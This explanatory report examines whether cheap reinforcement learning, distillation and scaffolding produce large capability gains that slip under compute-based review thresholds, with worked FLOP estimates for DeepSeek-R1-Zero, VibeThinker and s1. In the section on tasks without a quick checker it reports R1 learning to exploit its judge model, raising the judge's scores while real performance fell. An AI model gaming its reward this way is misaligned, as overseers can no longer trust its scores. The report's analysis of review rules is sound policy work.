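# Large capability gains from cheap post-training, distillation and scaffolding, and what they mean for compute-based review of AI experiments

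## The three methods and the review rules they test

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, write text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. For years the dependable way to get a better model was to use more computation, or "compute", to train it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of notable models between 2010 and 2024. Some legislators and developers concluded that if ability follows compute, the size of a training run is a reasonable guide to how closely anyone needs to examine it.

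Three methods cast doubt on that conclusion. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or leave it unchanged and build better software around it. Any of these can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. If the resulting gains are large, a rule based on the size of the run will miss some of the most important experiments.

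### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pre-training. The developer starts with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network predicts the next token, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very good at following instructions.

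Post-training is everything the developer does to a model's weights after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good score. Historically, post-training used a small share of training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that pre-training used 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act.

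Once a model is trained, the computation used to run it is called inference compute. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with training, but with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the compute used for training. People rarely use a model on its own, and instead use a product that gives it web search, files, or a place to run code. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code as an example of a product whose extra ability comes from this design work and not from extra training.

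### The three methods

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model isn't shown how to solve the tasks. It tries each one several times, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that succeeded.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can gain abilities with much less training than the teacher needed to develop them. It may learn from the teacher's text or, where the developer has access, from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

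A scaffold (some sources say "harness") is software around a model that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It may supply tools, keep notes, allow repeated attempts, or split a job among several copies of the model. Similarly, an accountant with a calculator, a filing cabinet and an hour to check her work will prepare a better tax return than she would in her head, even though she is no cleverer.

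### Counting the computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Rules about training runs mostly concern total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed.

Two conversions do nearly all the work. The first starts from the model:

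**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Generating text involves no correction, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. This matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes to generating the model's own attempts. In networks that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

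For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared that figure with a more detailed calculation and found a difference of about 6%.

The second conversion starts from the hardware:

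**training FLOP ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second**

A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The useful rate is lower than the advertised peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% of peak as typical for large runs. Its example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 days of time on the V100, an older Nvidia chip, or 60,000 GPU-hours. The V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed 30% the useful rate is 37.5 trillion. Multiplying 60,000 by 3,600 and by 37.5 trillion gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the run.

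As a rule of thumb for newer experiments, a thousand hours on an Nvidia H100 is about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation of a peak near 10¹⁵ operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) assumed a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which it called optimistic. At that price, the thousand hours would cost $1,800. Llama 3.1 405B took some 26,000 times as much computation. The largest runs have since used even more, and xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP.

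These figures are approximate. Across 23 models with enough published detail to use both conversions, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference that size rarely matters when a rule's thresholds are a factor of ten or a hundred apart.

### Review by the size of the run

Compute-tiered review means that the amount of compute an experiment uses determines how much scrutiny it gets. In a hypothetical three-tier scheme, a researcher runs experiments below 10²³ FLOP without review. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, she logs the experiment and fills in a short self-assessment of what the model might become able to do. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, someone outside the team examines the plan before the run starts. The two thresholds are the points at which the European Commission's guidelines presume a model to be general-purpose and to carry systemic risk,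 according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Review rules use training compute mainly because it can be calculated before a run starts. At that point the model cannot be tested and has no users to count, but the developer has already chosen the model size and quantity of data in order to book the chips, and the FLOP count can be calculated from those two figures. Epoch AI adds that compute figures are comparable across organisations, though Erben and colleagues caution that there is no standard way to measure compute yet. Heim and Koessler add that compute is simple and inexpensive to calculate, that a cloud provider can check chip usage without seeing the developer's data or design, and that a developer who trains with less compute to avoid a rule generally ends up with a worse model. Compute also corresponds to spending.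 Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million, so a threshold in that range does not affect universities and small firms.

Compute is widely understood to be only a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" and says it should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The European Commission also concedes that compute is imperfect but holds that nothing better is available for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position in *Measuring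 Training Compute*, accepting compute as a stand-in until measures of ability mature.

Defenders of compute-based review want compute to serve as a first filter, followed by proper tests of the model, so the objection that compute is a crude proxy does little to refute them. The filter can flag too much, because the later tests will clear the harmless cases, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody will test those. Post-training, distillation and scaffolding could cause such misses by producing large capability gains with little compute.

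### The same experiment, counted two ways

Whether the filter misses an experiment depends on which compute it counts. Marginal compute is what the experiment itself uses. Cumulative compute adds the compute that went into the base model and, if the rule includes it, the teacher.

The Allen Institute for AI made its Tülu 405B model by post-training Llama 3.1 405B. One stage was preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The base model took about 4 × 10²⁵, roughly 80,000 times as much. The table applies the illustrative tiers to this case and three others.

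| Experiment | Marginal FLOP | Cumulative FLOP | Tier by marginal count | Tier by cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold around Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Runs freely | Examined first |
| Preference tuning of Tülu 405B | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Runs freely | Examined first |
| Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B (rough estimate by Erben and colleagues) | 3.5 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Logged | Examined first |
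| 1,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens (invented) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²² | Runs freely | Runs freely |

Neither count sorts these experiments well. Almost everything passes under the marginal count, while under the cumulative count every change to a big model goes to the top tier, even an afternoon's fine-tuning for a more polite tone. Heim and Koessler objected to counting post-training partly because developers all over the world repeatedly fine-tune the same base models, and re-measuring each version would overwhelm both the developers and the regulator. They recommended counting only pre-training.

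For a distilled model, a review rule must also specify how much of the teacher's compute to count. Epoch AI separates the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce training material. If training the student takes 10²² FLOP and training the teacher took 10²⁶, including the teacher's training multiplies the count by about ten thousand. Erben and colleagues would exclude the teacher's training and the generation of text that any other model could reuse, but would count the compute used to run a teacher that supplies token probabilities during the student's training. Excluding reusable text has some logic, since it resembles any other dataset, but two students of similar ability can get different counts depending on how they were taught.

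### The claim under test

The claim is that these methods produce large gains and that the experiments behind them fall below the compute tiers that trigger review. Recent papers on regulation tend to assert both points together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, lists inference-time methods, distillation and fine-tuning as ways to get past a compute threshold, and puts fine-tuning at typically under 1% of pre-training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a system that samples repeatedly and reasons at length.

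The parts are worth keeping separate because an experiment can satisfy one and fail the other. The Tülu preference tuning was certainly small, but the gain that Erben and colleagues report for the technique is small too, from 58.2 to 61.2 on an average of several tests. OpenAI's o1 is the reverse case, with a large gain from extra training that may not have been small. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, its probable base, and finds a rise from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the base's pre-training compute, but that could still be large in absolute terms. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either stage. If the base took 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that would be 10²⁴, which would be logged under the illustrative scheme.

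Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator could set its threshold about ten times lower to leave room for future post-training. That margin is a usable test of whether a gain is large. It covers a method worth less than a tenfold increase in training compute, but not one worth a hundredfold increase. Heim and Koessler cite 5 to 20 times for the methods of 2023, a range that starts inside the margin and ends outside it. Evidence against the first part would include gains that stay inside the margin, gains that appear on one maths test but not on other work, and gains that shrink once the base model gets an equally careful prompt. The case would also be weaker if the base model could already do the task given enough tries, since a thorough examination of it might then have revealed the ability.

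The second part fails if large gains require large training runs. There is some reason to expect this at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the training compute in leading models. Any accurate count of compute would include runs that large. The second part also fails if the reported budgets omit enough compute to push the experiment over a review threshold, such as compute used for abandoned attempts or to generate the teacher's outputs. If the rule counts compute cumulatively, including the base model's training, an experiment on a large base model never falls below the tiers, and only experiments on small base models remain a concern. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold works only while the models developers can train beneath it stay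 harmless.

Experts have tended to doubt the claim. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought post-training would keep improving but was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that if developers kept one base model and improved it only by cheap post-training, this would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but they saw no sign of it happening. Their evidence was that training compute was still climbing, which reflects what the leading companies were spending. Estimating how far a small team could get with a base model somebody else had paid for requires looking at experiments with small budgets.

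## Experiments with low-budget reinforcement learning

The simplest way to find out what reinforcement learning can do on a small budget is to test a base model before and after training it on problems with checkable answers. If the test conditions match, the training caused the difference in scores. Several teams have published both the scores and the GPU-hours the training took, and most of them used the same algorithm or a close variant.

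### One training step

That algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) In one step, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm scores each answer against its group, then adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average answers more likely. The score is called the advantage:

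**advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose the problem is to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 7, and the model's four answers are 128, 127, 128 and 142. The correct count is 128, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and since every reward lies 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get −1. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, including those in unnecessary steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

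If only one of the four answers were correct, it would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success moves the model further than a common one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To keep training stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

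The zero-advantage case makes the starting model very important. With 16 answers per problem, a model that solves each problem 15.6% of the time will get at least one right in about 93% of groups. At a success rate of 0.6%, it will do so in only 9% of groups, and it learns nothing from the computation used on the rest. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* likewise says that reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that is already good.

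### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented run is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. The training used no worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (a maths result that matched the known answer, or code that passed its tests) and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

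Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The model's average score on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over repeated attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The run used 512 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for about 198 hours. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists this as 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour. Further work to produce the finished DeepSeek-R1 brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. Neither total includes V3's training or the team's earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

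The low starting score exaggerates the gain, because a base model can fail a maths exam simply by following instructions badly. DeepSeek's V3, made from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero scored about 39 points higher than V3, compared with 62 points higher than the base model, which is still a large improvement for $202,000.

Memorisation could also explain some of the AIME result, because V3's training data ran to July 2024, months after the exam, and DeepSeek's filter could miss reworded copies of the problems. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after the cutoff. V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1-Zero scored 88.1%, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of the AIME result.

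Outside mathematics, the results vary widely. R1-Zero beat V3 on GPQA Diamond, the hard science questions (75.8% against 59.1%), and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems (50.0% against 36.2%). On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, it barely led (43.2% against 42.0%). On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, the score fell from 49.6% to 12.2%, and the score for following instructions dropped by about 40 points. DeepSeek recovered most of these losses in R1 with further, more conventional training.

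Some of the gain also requires extra compute every time someone uses the model, because longer answers take more compute to generate. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. When the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both answer length and the score jumped.

### Checking the one-fifth estimate

Epoch AI has estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about one-fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. The published GPU-hours imply a much smaller share. The reinforcement learning took 101,000 H800-hours, which is 3.8% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI itself calculated for V3's pre-training.

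The gap comes mainly from a guess about batch size. When Epoch AI made its estimate, soon after R1's release, DeepSeek had not said how many questions and answers went into each step. Epoch AI borrowed the values from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and warned that this was the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. That made 65,536 answers per step, when the real number was 512. Epoch AI also assumed 8,000 steps, 4,000 tokens per answer, and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token (the usual six, plus two for V3's unusually compute-intensive attention mechanism). Its estimate came to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training.

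With the actual batch size and number of steps, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training. The true figure is probably higher because answers got longer late in the run, but it would stay below 1% even if answers averaged 10,000 tokens.

Converting from GPU-hours, at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per thousand hours, gives 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the run, roughly ten to twenty times the count from tokens. The most likely explanation is that the chips were idle most of the time. The model wrote its answers in rounds of 8,192, which makes about 650 rounds of 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI assumed, one answer of the original maximum length takes 11 minutes, and much of the cluster can sit idle while the last few answers finish.

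For conventional training, the two conversions agree to within a factor of 1.4 on average, but they put R1-Zero on opposite sides of 10²³ FLOP, where the illustrative scheme starts logging experiments. This makes the threshold hard to apply. Including V3's pre-training brings the total to a little over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still in the logging tier. Even with Epoch AI's original estimate, R1-Zero would not have required outside review under either a marginal or a cumulative count.

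### Runs for a few thousand dollars

Other teams have spent far less on far smaller models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model trained mostly on mathematical text. Weibo trained VibeThinker mainly on public datasets, with some synthetic data added. The paper also lists the cost of UC Berkeley's DeepScaleR, a model of the same size that started from a small model DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs.

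The FLOP figures in the table assume that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is high for reinforcement learning, so the true figures are probably lower. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H800.

| Run | Starting model | GPU-hours | Cost | FLOP | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 101,000 (H800) | $202,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 15.6 → 77.9 |
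| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 6.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 28.5 → 43.1 |

VibeThinker's result is the most striking, but it did not come from reinforcement learning alone. Weibo first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, a form of distillation, then applied a variant of GRPO that gives most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. Xu and colleagues give no benchmark scores from between the two stages, so nobody outside Weibo can tell how much of the 74-point gain came from each. Fine-tuning first makes sense because the base model scored 0.6% on HMMT 2025, another maths contest. At that rate, most of the groups of answers GRPO uses for such problems would contain no success to learn from.

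DeepScaleR comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the Berkeley team started with a model that had already been distilled. The model gained 15 points on AIME 2024, 9 on AIME 2025, and less than 5 each on science questions and contest programming. That is a respectable gain for $4,500, but much smaller than VibeThinker's headline result would lead one to expect.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an even smaller reinforcement learning stage. The model was first fine-tuned on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning then took 90 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pre-training compute. Such percentages can be misleading. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was also trained on another model's reasoning first, used less than 1% of the original base model's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning.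 But that was still a larger run than R1-Zero's, at 140,000 H100-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI's conversion.

VibeThinker's total compute would reach 10²³ FLOP only if failed attempts and other unreported compute added up to about seventeen times the reported training compute. Failed attempts alone seem unlikely to add that much, but the total could easily reach 10²³ FLOP under a rule that also counted the teacher's training.

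Academic researchers now routinely do runs on this scale. Each experiment in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) took four to five days on two Nvidia GH200 chips, or roughly 200 GPU-hours and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $500. A compute threshold low enough to include these experiments would also include much of the university research on language models.

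VibeThinker slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, on AIME 2024 (80.3 against 79.8), but it scored 46.7 on GPQA Diamond against R1's 71.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model may not have room for that much general knowledge. They also argue that the maths scores can't come from memory, since Alibaba released the base model in September 2024 and VibeThinker did well on contests from 2025. The base model can't have seen those contests, but Weibo assembled its own training data later, and for that data Xu and colleagues rely on a filter for overlapping runs of ten words.

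### Runs that gained little

Many similar experiments have produced small gains, which get less attention. In 2024, DeepSeek's first use of GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's scores by four to six points on each of four tests. Xu and colleagues note that many academic projects starting from VibeThinker's base model report AIME 2024 scores well below 20. One widely discussed fine-tuning method raised the score from 6.7 to 6.87.

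*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) gives a better idea of what a standard recipe does, because it applies such a recipe to four models as a baseline for comparison. Average scores across maths, science, general knowledge and coding rose by 10 to 17 points. On AIME 2024, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rose from 2.3 to 7.1, and the largest Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 11.3 to 20.4.

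Some of those points may not reflect better reasoning. Before training, the smallest model scored 7.9% on GPQA, where random guessing among four options would get 25%. A model that scores that far below chance is mostly failing to give a readable answer. After training it scored 22.6%, still below chance, so the entire improvement could come from learning to answer in the right form. VibeThinker's base model had the same problem, scoring 16.4% on GPQA Diamond, but its rise to 46.7% is too large for formatting alone to explain.

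If researchers test the base model without first showing it a few examples of the answer format, the gain they measure after reinforcement learning includes better formatting as well as new ability and better elicitation (bringing out an ability the model already had).

### Coding and agent tasks in 2026

The 2025 scores now look ordinary. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose small model, scores 79.8 on AIME 2025, above VibeThinker-1.5B's 74.4. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Weibo's 3-billion-parameter successor to VibeThinker-1.5B scores 91.4 on AIME 2025 and 94.3 on AIME 2026, level with open models a few hundred times its size. The paper doesn't give a training cost or a score for the base model, so the result is evidence of how capable a small model can become, but not of how cheaply.

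The larger change is in programming. VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2 on the version of LiveCodeBench where its predecessor scored 51.1. Xu and colleagues also tested it on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, recent enough that memorisation is unlikely to explain its results. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger general model, passed 111. Contest problems suit this kind of training because they are short and self-contained, and a program can check the answers perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the 3-billion-parameter model is the better programmer overall. VibeThinker-3B also trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, 70.2 to 91.9.

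Evidence on agent tasks, where a model has to use tools over several steps, is thinner. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used plain GRPO, with no distillation stage, to teach a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 9.2% to between 27% and 31% on average, depending on the reward, and to 35% in the best run. The model had not trained on six of the seven test sets, so the skill carried over to new questions, although the model was still wrong most of the time. The experiments used a single machine with four GPUs, which would amount to less than 3,000 GPU-hours even if it ran continuously for a month.

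The same experiment showed that results depend heavily on details such as the choice of reward, which compute counts don't record. Rewarding only exactly correct answers did worst in every repetition, even when success was also measured by exact correctness. Rewards that gave partial credit did better. This fits how GRPO works, because a weak model rewarded only for perfect answers will produce many groups in which every reward is zero.

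*RSI Arena* (2026) tested the link between compute and results more directly. Ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model and were not confined to reinforcement learning. The correlation between the GPU-hours an agent used and its model's progress on benchmarks was −0.01. The agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others that had taken about 1,000 each. Ten agents are too few to show that compute doesn't matter, but at this scale it predicted results poorly.

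One of those 1,000-hour models, trained by the agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made only a narrow gain. It scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, against 21.7 for Nvidia's own instruction-tuned model. On another test it scored 10.3, because 1,335 of its 1,584 answers weren't in the required format. In those cases, it had often run out of space before it finished reasoning.

### Tasks without a quick checker

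Maths and contest programming suit reinforcement learning because checking an answer takes seconds. Ordinary software engineering takes longer to check. Guo and colleagues say they did little large-scale training on it for this reason, and that R1 improved only modestly there as a result. For writing and other open-ended work they used a second model as the judge, and the model in training learned to exploit it. The judge's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so the team used the judge only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training.

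The same constraint probably affects which dangerous abilities a small team could train this way. Hacking seems well suited to it, because a program can confirm within seconds that an attempted break-in to a test computer has worked. Laboratory work in biology can't be checked that quickly. None of the low-budget runs described here measured either ability before and after training, so the link between higher AIME scores and dangerous abilities is an inference. Guo and colleagues do warn that if someone gets past R1's safeguards, its stronger reasoning makes its harmful plans more workable.

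It is also unclear how far these results apply to the most capable models. Nearly all the large gains came from base models with little or no previous training in reasoning, where the first improvements are the easiest. Epoch AI observes that R1-Zero's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of its training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many steps as the last. Leading developers have already trained their current models with long reinforcement learning runs, so another $8,000 of this training would probably improve one of them much less than it improved a small maths model with no previous reinforcement learning.

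## Experiments with distillation from stronger models

The cheapest strong results so far, such as VibeThinker's, came from models that had learned from worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. Distillation lets a developer skip most of the trial and error, because the teacher has already found methods that work. The three main ways to distill a model differ in which model writes the training text and how much of the teacher's output the student learns from.

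### Three forms of distillation

The classic form trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

**loss at one position = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)**

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the next token could be 7, 8 or 9. The teacher gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The three terms are 0.66, 0 and −0.16, so the loss is 0.50. It would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

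In the second form, the teacher answers a set of questions, and the developer fine-tunes the student on those answers as if a person had written them. The loss at each position is −ln(q) for the token the teacher chose. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an American AI company, explains that this leads to the same target as matching probabilities, since the teacher's samples reflect its probabilities on average. Only this form works when the developer can see just the teacher's text, as with most commercial models.

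A student trained on the teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no training in how to recover, and errors accumulate over a long answer.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. The teacher then reads it and assigns a probability to each token the student wrote:

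**loss = average over the student's tokens of ln(q) − ln(p)**

In the example above, if the student writes 9, the penalty is ln(0.5) − ln(0.1) = 1.61. If it writes 7, the penalty is −1.10, which acts as a reward. The training program reverses the sign of these values and uses them as advantages in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in GRPO, where all tokens in an answer share the same one.

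Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated it as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding words.

The first loss averages over the teacher's probabilities and the third over the student's. PKU ML Agent Group's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a set of slides from Peking University, describes the first as pushing the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, and the third as pushing it toward the teacher's most likely outputs. On-policy distillation therefore can't easily teach outputs the student never produces, so developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first to give it a reasonable start.

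### Why the reasoning matters more than the answer

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most about ten bits of information. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit. A written solution can be thousands of tokens long, and the student can learn from each one. Thinking Machines Lab likewise says that the information per attempt is roughly fixed in reinforcement learning but grows with the length of the text in distillation.

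The reasoning is also easier to learn from than the answer alone. Each step follows from the previous ones, so the student can learn to predict it and reuse the same kind of step on other problems. Going from a question to a three-digit number in one step is too hard to learn this way, and a student trained only on answers may just memorise them.

Some of the reasoning in the training data can even be wrong. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) built a training set from R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that reached a wrong answer.

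### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known distillation experiment. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, mostly maths and code. Another 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total.

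DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on this set for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning. Training the 32-billion-parameter student took an estimated 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (six times the parameters times the tokens). That is about 1,400 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $3,000.

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, not far below R1's 79.8. Alibaba's instruction-tuned model of the same size and generation scored 26.7. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 69.7. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, notes that, according to DeepSeek, these students beat small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a small model seldom solves a hard problem, so GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce.

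AIME has only 30 problems, so individual scores are noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the 32-billion-parameter student through AIME 2024 dozens of times and got scores from 60% to 80%, averaging about 71%. DeepSeek's figure is consistent with these results, but a ten-point difference between two single runs is very weak evidence that one model is better.

The Hindustan Times, citing a study published in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on "a popular mathematics test" rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. The number of examples suggests that this was one of the R1 distilled models, but the article doesn't name the paper, the model or the test, and 45.8 doesn't match any of the AIME 2024 scores above. The article also doesn't say what kind of model scored 14.6%. If it was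 a raw base model, some of the 31-point gain could be better formatting. The figure is consistent with DeepSeek's own results but adds little to them.

### s1 and the thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest training set that would still produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.

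The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning took five passes over 4.7 million tokens, and 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The two conversions give:

- from the model: 6 × 32 billion × 4.7 million × 5 = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- from the hardware: 6.9 GPU-hours × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The higher figure is still ten thousand times below the illustrative logging threshold. At $2 an hour, the run cost about $14.

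The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0, or from 8 problems solved to 15. Scores on larger tests also rose, from 84.0 to 92.6 on a set of 500 competition problems and from 49.0 to 56.6 on GPQA Diamond. The team could also make the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which raised the AIME score to 56.7 but used more inference compute.

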